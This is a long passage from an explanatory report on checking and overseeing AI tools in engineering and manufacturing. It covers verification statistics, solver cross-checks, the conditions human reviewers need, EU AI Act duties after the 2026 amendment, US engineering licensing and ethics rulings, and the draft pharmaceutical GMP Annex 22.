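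An automated check can go wrong because the software misapplies the written rule or because the rule leaves out something the company needs. Suppose the company needs a bracket that holds the motor safely, and the rule specifies a 10 mm hole 60 mm from the weld. The software might measure from the edge of the hole instead of its centre, and spoiled designs like Tan's can reveal such mistakes. But testing the software against the rule won't reveal whether the rule leaves out something the bracket needs.

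For example, both ways of dimensioning the motor hole pass a test of the bracket's current shape, but only one will keep the motor in the right place when a colleague lengthens the plate.

Dividing the checks between software and people can also leave some things unchecked. If software checks the dimensions and the engineer checks only the strength, nobody may check whether a spanner can reach the bolts. Tan's framework therefore calls for evidence that the rules and human judgements together cover the whole requirement. That evidence generally has to come from engineering judgement. A company could reduce the risk by having someone look over the finished design without a checklist.

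Tan also works out when AI with an automatic check does better than the process it replaces. Let a be the share of AI outputs that the check accepts, and q the old process's error rate on those same jobs. Among the accepted outputs, let e be the share that break the written rule, and g the share that obey the rule but still don't meet the need. If the company handles rejected jobs as well as it did before, then

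gain in the share of good results ≥ a(q − e − g).

Suppose the check accepts 80% of AI-drawn brackets, and engineers used to make mistakes on 4% of those jobs. The check never accepts a drawing that breaks the rule, but 1% of the accepted drawings are unsuitable for some other reason. The share of good drawings rises by 0.8 × (4 − 0 − 1) = 2.4 percentage points.

But the check may accept mostly simple brackets, on which engineers made mistakes only 0.5% of the time. The result is then 0.8 × (0.5 − 0 − 1) = −0.4 points, so the company would have got more good drawings without the AI. It would not notice this if it compared the AI's error rate with its engineers' error rate on all brackets, including difficult ones.

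The assumption about rejected jobs can also be wrong, because an engineer who has seen the AI's rejected drawing may copy part of it, including the mistake. The company can keep the rejected drawing from her until she has made her own.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an AI tool has done 300 jobs without a known failure. As in the calculation for the inspection camera's false alarms, the chance of n independent jobs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

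(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%, and with 30 it is about 10%. One failure in 300 trials raises the 1% bound to about 1.6%.

A bound of 1% may not be low enough. In the inspection example, about 1 in 1,390 of the brackets that the camera passed was defective. To support a failure rate that low, a tool would need to complete almost 4,200 jobs without a failure.

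The bound applies only to the tool and the kind of work in the trials. The company has to start counting trials again if the vendor replaces the underlying language model, or if the company switches from steel brackets to aluminium ones or from brackets to gearboxes. The original 300 trials may still be a reason for some optimism.

The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred versions of one bracket may all fail to expose the same weakness, so they are much weaker evidence than 300 different parts. The company must fix the acceptance threshold before the trials, because one chosen afterward to exclude every failure will produce a clean record.

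Someone also has to be able to recognise a failure. If reviewers notice only 80% of failures, 300 apparently clean trials support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.25% instead of 1%.

A workshop that designs 50 different brackets a year would need six years to collect 300 trials, and its AI assistant would probably change several times before then. Calibrated gates therefore suit frequent, repetitive work such as inspection records. For one-off designs, engineers have to rely on deterministic tests, solver runs and their own judgement.

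### Confirming a prediction with a solver

An obvious way to check a surrogate model is to run the solver. Santosh Kini, the simulation manager Wong interviewed, calls this "solver in the loop" and recommends either a full solver run or spot checks.

Random spot checks are more useful for estimating how often a surrogate is wrong than for catching a particular error. Suppose a surrogate ranks 200 bracket designs and is badly wrong about five of them. If the engineer runs the solver on 20 designs chosen at random, she has only a 41% chance of including any of the five. A single full run on the design she intends to build shows whether the surrogate was wrong about that one. She has particular reason to check it because searches tend to favour designs that the surrogate overrates.

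She makes one confirming solver run instead of 200. But if training the surrogate took 300 solver runs, she would have needed fewer runs without it. In that case, the surrogate reduces the total only if she uses it for further searches. Bruno Lecointre, who leads AI work on simulation at Keysight, also told Wong that companies have to weigh how much to invest in training.

Running the solver reveals the surrogate's approximation errors, but not mistakes in the setup they share, such as treating the weld as perfectly rigid. A good check should therefore have different sources of error from the tool it checks.

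Suppose a tool makes five errors in 100 jobs and a second check misses one error in ten. If the check's misses are unrelated to what caused the errors, 0.5 errors get through on average. But if half of the tool's errors come from an input the check also uses, such as a wrong load in a common file, the check may miss all of those. If it still misses one in ten of the rest, an average of 2.75 errors get through, more than five times as many.

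| Check on a predicted stress | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second surrogate trained on the same solver runs | Chance differences in training | Gaps in the runs; a wrong load; the rigid weld |
| The solver, with the same set-up | The surrogate's error on this design | A wrong load; the rigid weld |
| The bending formula, with the load from the motor's data sheet | A wrong load or unit | Small errors; effects of the weld and hole |
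| A load test on a finished bracket | Mistaken assumptions about the weld | Loads and conditions outside the test |

The formula is the crudest calculation in the table, but it can catch a wrong load that a more precise solver run would repeat. A second language model is a weaker check than it may seem, because more capable models make more similar mistakes, according to research that Tan cites. Cross-checking still helped in the finite element tests by Hamdi and colleagues, so it is worth adding to the other checks.

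### What a human reviewer needs

Some checks will always need a person, and that person needs the right conditions to do them well. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists four conditions from earlier research. The reviewer must have a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The paper covers decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, but an inspector needs the same things.

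From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A factory could similarly discourage an inspector if it let her stop the line but complained each time she did.

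Targets can also discourage careful review. In Robodebt, Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed notices without reviewing them properly. An inspector whose bonus depends on how many brackets ship has a similar reason to accept the camera's results without checking them.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) deliberately put twelve experienced graders under time pressure, giving them 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but they found that this saved little effort and that they couldn't finish.

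Repeating the work independently may be the right check for a bracket above a walkway, even if it saves no time. For less important work, the graders suggested looking mainly at unusual answers, full or zero marks, and cases where a student might wrongly fail. Two groups designed screens without an "accept" button for each answer, so that users wouldn't feel they had to regrade everything. The study didn't test whether these ideas help people find more errors.

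In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), eight university tutors spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. They found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their comments changed the assistant. In the last weeks, a new filter gave them some variety by letting them choose which conversations to review. The researchers also changed the assistant once in response to the comments, but the tutors still doubted that their work had much effect.

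An inspector may have the same doubts if she never learns what happened to the brackets she rejected. The factory could cut open some of their welds and show her the results, which would also help her improve. The study was small and took place at a university, so we can't tell from it how much this would help on a production line.

The same paper argues that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight. It also says reviewers need some ability to judge independently of the system. An engineer can protect that independence by writing down the stress she expects before she opens the AI's result. If she has written 180 and the AI reports 90, the discrepancy is much harder to overlook.

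The order of the work can't make up for a bad tool, though. The EDPS paper warns that companies may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its errors. In the inspection example, a camera that missed 50 cracked brackets instead of seven would need repair or replacement, because even reviewers who caught 80% of those misses would still miss ten.

### Which decisions should wait for approval

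People can't review every output carefully. If an AI system produces 300 recommendations overnight and each takes two minutes to consider, the reviewer needs ten hours. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model*, a trade article based on interviews with software executives, advises manufacturers to sort decisions by their consequences, how easily someone can reverse them, and how uncertain they are. Small stock adjustments within agreed limits might go ahead automatically, while a change to a production recipe would wait for a person to review it.

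The choice between a person, a solver and a fixed rule has to take account of what the factory is doing at the time. Stopping a machine may be harmless during a planned changeover but can be disastrous in the middle of a time-sensitive process, and a fixed list of "safe" actions would not reflect this difference.

The article also suggests giving the AI more authority over one type of decision at a time, as it builds a good record, and reducing that authority when conditions change. It offers no data on how well this works, but the rule of three gives a rough idea of how long the record must be. After thirty sound recommendations about stock levels, the failure rate could still be almost 10%, and that record is no evidence of how well the AI recommends changes to a welding temperature.

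For operational technology, CISA and its partners distinguish AI that recommends changes from AI that makes them. Recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Where AI updates control logic directly, they suggest adding points where a person can intervene, based on safety limits or a different sensor. On the welding line, for example, the AI might adjust the temperature freely within a narrow range but need the operator's approval to go beyond it.

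### A fallback that people can use

The reviewer also needs a fallback for when she rejects an output or the tool stops working. According to the EDPS paper, it is wrong to assume that an automated system will hand control to a person in an unusual situation, since it may have no mechanism for doing so. An outside signal, such as a temperature limit on the welding machine, is a safer trigger for that handover than the AI's own assessment that it can't handle the situation.

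CISA and its partners advise plants to record a known good state that they can restore from a backup. For the welding line, this could be the last settings that produced sound welds before the AI began to adjust them. The agencies also want logs to distinguish the AI from human users. Otherwise, an investigator might blame an operator for a setting the AI had changed.

The agencies want a plant's existing safety and incident procedures to include a plan for bypassing a failed AI system. Such a plan works only if the plant has enough people to carry it out. Inspecting the whole batch of 10,000 brackets by hand takes almost 14 hours. A factory with one inspector on an eight-hour shift therefore has to slow the line, hold the brackets or bring in more staff, and it is better to decide which before the camera fails.

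### Whether the review is worth the time

Careful review can use up much of the time an AI tool saves. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to write a set of toolpaths by hand and gets three sets in 100 wrong. With an AI tool, she spends five minutes per set, but ten in 100 are wrong. A quick review takes ten minutes per set and catches six of the ten faulty sets. A thorough one takes 40 minutes and catches nine. She redoes each rejected set by hand.

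| For 100 sets of toolpaths | By hand | AI, quick review | AI, thorough review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing or reviewing | 100 hours | 25 hours | 75 hours |
| Redoing rejected sets | 0 | 6 hours | 9 hours |
| Total | 100 hours | 31 hours | 84 hours |
| Wrong sets that reach the machine | 3 | 4 | 1 |

These invented figures leave out any new mistakes in the redone sets. Compared with programming by hand, using the tool with a thorough review saves 16 hours and lets fewer errors through, while using it with a quick review saves 69 hours but lets one more error through. Choosing the thorough review over the quick one adds 53 hours and stops three more errors, or about 18 hours per error. The extra time is worthwhile if a wrong toolpath can wreck the machine's spindle, but not if it would only spoil a cheap piece of aluminium.

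An automatic check could reduce the number of errors that get past a quick review. If software that simulates the cutter's movements caught five of the ten wrong sets first, a quick review that still caught 60% of the rest would let through two instead of four. The remaining errors might be subtler, though, so the programmer might catch a smaller share of them.

Someone also has to prepare and maintain the automatic checks. Before the spar run, Tan wrote records for all 17 units, fixed the criteria and tested the CAD checker on 32 cases. For a single spar, that may well have taken longer than drawing the part by hand. Tan had no manual process to compare it with and does not claim to have saved time. A company that makes hundreds of similar brackets could spread the preparation work across them by reusing the checks, as long as it kept testing whether the checks still covered what each new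 bracket had to do.

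## What do the law and professional rules require?

The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It changed the test for high-risk systems and postponed the duties that apply to them. Few of the tools that a company might use on the bracket are high-risk under the amended Act.

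The Act is binding law, so authorities can enforce it with fines. Professional bodies set their own duties, and an engineer can breach these without breaking any law. Other advice is voluntary, including the December 2025 guidance on operational technology from CISA and its partners.

### Which tools are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because the Act's Annex III lists its use. Most entries concern areas such as policing, schooling and credit, but the two that matter to industry cover AI that protects the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and AI that monitors or evaluates workers. A program that ranks inspectors by the cracks they miss could therefore be high-risk even if the camera they use is not.

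A system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. To qualify, it must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the law.

Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to protect people or property by preventing or reducing a danger, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, determines the intended purpose.

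The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces two paragraphs that the amendment added to Article 6. An AI system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, automation, convenience or quality control. But if its failure would endanger health and safety, it counts as a safety component even if the vendor labels it "quality control".

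| Tool | Part of a regulated product? | Safety purpose, or danger if it fails? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD assistant that sets the load on the bracket | No | Danger is possible, through a weak design | Probably not |
| Camera that looks for scratches | Perhaps, as part of an inspection machine | No | No |
| Camera that looks for cracked welds | Perhaps, as part of an inspection machine | Danger is possible, through a cracked bracket | Probably not, but arguable |
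| Vision system that stops a press when a hand enters it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the press or the system needs an outside assessment |

The paragraph about dangerous failures does not cover the CAD assistant, even though a wrong load from the assistant could cause a motor to fall on someone. That paragraph applies only to components of a regulated product, and the assistant stays in the design office when the machine ships.

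The exclusion doesn't clearly apply to the crack-detecting camera, because finding cracks is a safety-related part of quality control. However, a missed crack makes the bracket dangerous, not the inspection machine that the camera belongs to. The amendment doesn't specify how direct the danger has to be, so a regulator could read it more broadly.

The vision system on the press plainly has a safety purpose. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a model that its maker trains once and freezes before sale, so even here a manufacturer may need legal advice.

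The CAD assistant probably falls outside the high-risk rules, even though its errors could kill someone, because these categories don't rank tools by the harm they can do. Product-safety law deals with that risk by holding the manufacturer responsible for the finished machine, whatever software helped to design it.

### What Articles 13, 14 and 26 require

Suppose a boiler maker adds an AI system that cuts the burner before the pressure gets too high. EU law on pressure equipment covers the boiler, and the AI has a safety purpose, so the AI is high-risk under the EU AI Act if the boiler needs an outside assessment. The Act divides the duties between the boiler maker, as provider, and the factory that runs the boiler, as deployer.

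| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the conditions that can reduce that accuracy, and known risks |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice faults, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

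Article 13 would require the provider to give the factory much of the information that Autodesk's cards leave out, such as error rates and the conditions under which those rates hold. Under Article 14, the provider can build some oversight measures into the boiler and specify others for the factory to carry out.

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act covers both an overseer's ability and their authority to oversee a tool. But it sets no minimum hours of training and no share of errors that an overseer must catch. A factory could comply on paper without testing whether its operators notice wrong outputs.

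The 2026 amendment postponed these three articles without changing their text. They will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

If the boiler maker lawfully sells one unit before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model after that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The maker would have to work out whether retraining the AI counts as a significant change.

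The amendment also strengthened the position of companies that adapt someone else's AI. If the boiler maker bought software that predicts maintenance needs and turned it into the pressure cut-off, it would become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The original supplier would then have to share its technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

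A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Autodesk's warning "Not for safety-critical use" might be enough, although it does not use the Act's terms. So the customers who most need a supplier's failure data may find that the supplier has already opted out of providing them.

### Who has to prevent automation bias

Under Article 14, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware that they may rely on it too much (the article's term is "automation bias"), especially when it gives information or recommendations for a person's decision.

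Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts too much of the duty on providers, because automation bias also depends on where and how people work, which providers don't control. They also question whether the law should require only awareness instead of regulating the risk of bias itself, and point out that such a requirement is hard to enforce.

Suppose an operator has to run two other machines while watching the boiler's AI, and she follows a false "normal" reading. The boiler maker can point to the warning in its manual, and the factory can say it followed that manual. Neither has clearly broken the awareness requirement, and the operator may have known about automation bias. In the life-support experiments, many students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis even though the researchers had warned them it could be wrong.

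It seems reasonable to read the "necessary support" that a deployer must give under Article 26(2) as including enough time and staff, which could fill the gap. However, the article doesn't mention automation bias, and it lets the factory decide how much support is necessary. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on the bias. A standard could, for instance, require a provider to test whether typical users catch planted errors, which would produce better evidence than a paragraph in the manual.

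### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 of the Act applies to far more companies, because it covers providers and deployers of AI systems generally. It has applied since 2 February 2025. Its original version required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

The amended version requires companies to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". They still have to consider what their staff already know and where they will use the system, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. The European Union made the change partly because the stricter duty burdened smaller firms. The European Commission now has to publish practical examples of how to comply.

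A bracket factory could probably meet this duty with a short course on how its AI tools work and fail. The factory wouldn't have to show that its inspector catches more cracks after the course, and the evidence on such courses gives little reason to assume she would.

### How machinery left the Act's direct rules

Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in Section A products, such as boilers and lifts, must meet the Act's requirements directly. For Section B products, the requirements must come from each product's own law. The 2026 amendment moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B to spare machine makers two overlapping sets of rules.

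The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it makes under powers given by a law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the parts of the AI Act listed in the amendment.

| Part of the AI Act | Subject | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 8 to 15 | Risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity | Yes |
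| Article 17 | The provider's quality management | Yes |
| Article 19 | Keeping the logs | Yes |
| Articles 72 and 73 | Monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents | Yes |
| Article 26 | The deployer's duties, including competent overseers | No |

The maker of the press will therefore have to design its vision system so that people can oversee it, but the list does not oblige the Commission to make the factory appoint anyone competent to do so. This is because the Machinery Regulation mainly governs the companies that make and sell machines. Separate EU law already requires employers to train workers who use work equipment, although that law was not written with AI in mind.

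The move also has an odd effect on the duty to support AI literacy, which is in Article 4. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the amended Act applies only a short list of its articles, and Article 4 is not on it. Read literally, this means that a factory must support AI literacy among staff who use a camera to check for scratches, but not among staff who work with a high-risk system that protects their hands from a press.

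Machine makers have binding safety duties even before the delegated acts apply. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Machinery Directive stays in force until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. From that date, the regulation's general health and safety requirements will cover machines with AI. For example, a control system that can learn or act with some autonomy must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

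In August 2026, no harmonised standards under the Machinery Regulation dealt with AI. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can presume that its machine meets the corresponding legal requirement. In the meantime, the amendment lets machine makers rely on standards written for the AI Act. According to EUROGIP, legislators meant to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

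### What "responsible charge" means for an engineer

In the United States, state law decides who may sign engineering work. A licensed engineer certifies a drawing by putting her seal on it, and she may do so only if she was in responsible charge, meaning that she directed and controlled the work herself. A binding North Carolina rule requires the engineer to have full professional knowledge of the work and be able to answer questions about its engineering decisions. She must also have the authority to change, reject or approve the work during development and at the end.

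According to training slides from NCDOT (2026), the state's transport department, the licensing board's penalties can include restricting an engineer's area of practice, requiring more education or making her retake an examination.

That board, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), applies the rule to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. An engineer who uses AI should:

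- give it only data that she has verified as accurate and complete;
- use it only on work in which she is already competent through education and experience;
- understand its capabilities and limitations;
- keep records of the inputs, the processing methods, her assessment of the tool and how she validated the results.

The most demanding requirement is that she must "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". This is reasonable for the stress in the bracket, because she can get a rough figure from the bending formula and a better one by running the solver.

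Other outputs are harder to reproduce. Suppose an AI program searches 10,000 shapes and proposes a bracket with unusual curved ribs. An engineer can confirm its strength with a solver but could not have found the shape herself. If "reproducing the output" means confirming the shape's strength, she can seal the drawing. If it means finding the same shape without AI, the guidelines would rule out one of the main uses of the technology. The first reading makes more sense, because her seal certifies that the bracket is adequate, not that she thought of it.

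Reproducing an output is not among the binding rule's main elements as the guidelines and the slides present them. That demand seems to come from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, as the board's own interpretation of what control requires. An engineer in the state would still be unwise to ignore it, since the board can discipline her.

Much manufacturing work falls outside these rules because most US states don't require a licence for engineers who design products for the manufacturer that employs them. The engineer who designs the bracket may therefore have no seal and no licensing board, unlike the consultant who certifies the walkway underneath it.

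### The ethics case on AI-assisted design

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US membership body, publishes opinions on how the NSPE code of ethics applies to sample cases. These opinions can influence what the profession expects, but they are not law. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* deals with an environmental engineer who used AI for two tasks after the mentor who reviewed her drafts retired. NSPE (2025) announced the case in a September newsletter.

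For one job, a report about a contaminant, the engineer gave the client's information to an AI program, checked the draft against journal articles and adjusted the wording. The other job was a set of plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. She used an AI drafting tool that was new to her, made some adjustments and gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

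The board reached different conclusions on the two jobs:

- **The report** was partly ethical. The engineer was competent and had checked it thoroughly, but she had put the client's private information into an open AI program without permission and had not included the necessary technical citations.
- **The plans** were unethical because she had sealed them without being in responsible charge. Using the AI tool was not unethical in itself.

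The opinion also quotes NSPE's definition of responsible charge, which excludes an engineer who only reviews documents after someone else has prepared them. Under a strict reading, an engineer who asks an AI assistant for a finished bracket design can't seal it, even after checking it carefully, because she wasn't involved in designing it.

It is unclear how much involvement is enough. The board accepted that the report was under the engineer's direction and control, although an AI program had written the first draft. She had gathered the information and refined the prompts, but the board relied mainly on her thorough checking of the draft. For design work, the board compares AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set the guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations, and accept the result only once she understands it. For the bracket, she could set the constraints by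 choosing the load, the material and the fixed faces herself before the assistant begins.

The comparison with an intern has a long history. In 1990 the board decided that engineers could ethically seal drawings made with computer-aided design software, whether they or people under their direction had prepared them. In 1998 it judged that an engineer with no experience of facilities design had acted unethically by offering that service after buying a CD-ROM. The CD-ROM's advertisement had promised that people who had never designed a highway could do so with a few clicks. In all three cases, the board took the view that engineers may use new tools but not as a substitute for judgement.

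The AI opinion is less consistent about disclosure. The board argues in its discussion that the code's rule on giving credit warranted telling the client, because AI had shaped the documents so fundamentally. But it concludes that the engineer had no professional or ethical obligation to disclose the AI unless her contract required it, though she should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. The conclusion presumably prevails, but a cautious engineer would tell the client. In North Carolina, she should keep records of the AI's inputs and outputs whether or not she tells the client.

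### A stricter draft rule for medicines

Medicine factories may soon have more detailed rules on AI than most other manufacturers. European regulators are adding an annex on AI to their guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which inspectors use when they visit factories. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a software vendor's overview, describes the annex as guidance separate from the binding obligations. A factory that ignored it would still have to convince inspectors that its own approach met the law.

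*Annex 22*, which is still a draft, was published in July 2025 by the EU and PIC/S, an international group of medicine inspectorates. It covers AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data reliability. For these critical uses, it allows only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. Language models should not be used for them. When language models are used for less critical work, a qualified person has to take responsibility for checking that their output is suitable.

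The vial-inspection system that Ferrari and colleagues built shows how the draft might apply, if the vials hold a medicine. Its model redraws each picture and measures the difference, a type of method that its developers call generative. The draft excludes "Generative AI" from critical uses but does not define the term in its glossary. A frozen model that always gives the same score for the same picture seems to meet the draft's aims, even if its developers call it generative, but the final text would be better if it made clear whether such models are excluded.

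Under the draft, a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To show this, a factory has to know how well its people perform and test the model on enough parts. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of defects and a new model catches 93 of 100 defective parts in a test. The 95% interval for the model runs from about 86% to 97%, so it could be worse than the inspectors. At the same catch rate, the factory would need to test about 400 defective parts to raise the bottom of the interval to 90%. The draft also calls for adequate numbers in each subgroup, such as each type of defect, which could multiply the number of parts needed.

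The draft treats human review as something that a company must manage and monitor. If a person makes the final decision and the company has tested the model less for that reason, it has to:

- describe the operator's responsibility before testing begins;
- monitor the operator's training and consistent performance, as it would for any manual process;
- keep records of the reviews, and possibly have the operator check every output.

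A company therefore can't excuse weak testing by adding a person to the process unless it also shows that the person performs well. Planting known errors, as described earlier, would be one way to show this. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement to monitor how consistently an overseer performs.

Other clauses cover problems that ordinary factories also face. The company has to watch for changes such as a deteriorating lamp, consider retesting after any change to the model or process, and, during testing, record which features of an image led to a decision. If the model's confidence is very low, the company should consider having it return "undecided". The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* summarises this as continuous oversight, with human review when necessary.

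The ban on language models in critical uses might not remain in the final annex. The consultation ended in October 2025, and the responses suggested some support for allowing these models. The European Medicines Agency's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop in June and July 2026 at which the agency asked experts whether automatic safeguards could make the models acceptable, how much human oversight they would still need, and whether they should still be barred from some decisions. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the Commission. The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026.

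### When someone has to review every output

US regulators have already applied existing law to AI in drug manufacturing. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter in April 2026 to a manufacturer that had reportedly used AI to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA treated the manufacturer's failure to review these documents as a violation of binding manufacturing rules. It added that an authorised person in the company's quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

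The article discusses how much review that means. If the FDA expects as much review for a well-tested tool as for an untested one, companies have little reason to invest in testing. The draft Annex 22 is better in principle because it ties the amount of human review to how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company has tested the model.

People can review every AI output and still miss errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a medicine manufacturer that used AI to rate the risk of deviations (departures from approved procedures). Its quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. A later review of several months' results showed that the tool had never rated a deviation at one site as high-risk. The model was trained on data from a factory that made sterile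 products, but this site did packaging. When a deviation report lacked words such as "sterile", the model rated the risk low or medium, even for some deviations that should have been rated high.

The reviewers had little chance of noticing because they saw one rating at a time. If 10% of deviations at a typical site are high-risk, a run of ten without a high rating has a 35% chance of happening anyway (0.9^10), so nobody would think it strange. For a run of 40, the chance is about 1.5%. That is a good reason to look at the site's deviations again, though it doesn't prove a fault, because a packaging site may really have fewer serious problems. The manufacturer now requires an assessment and a formal change before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it hasn't learned from.
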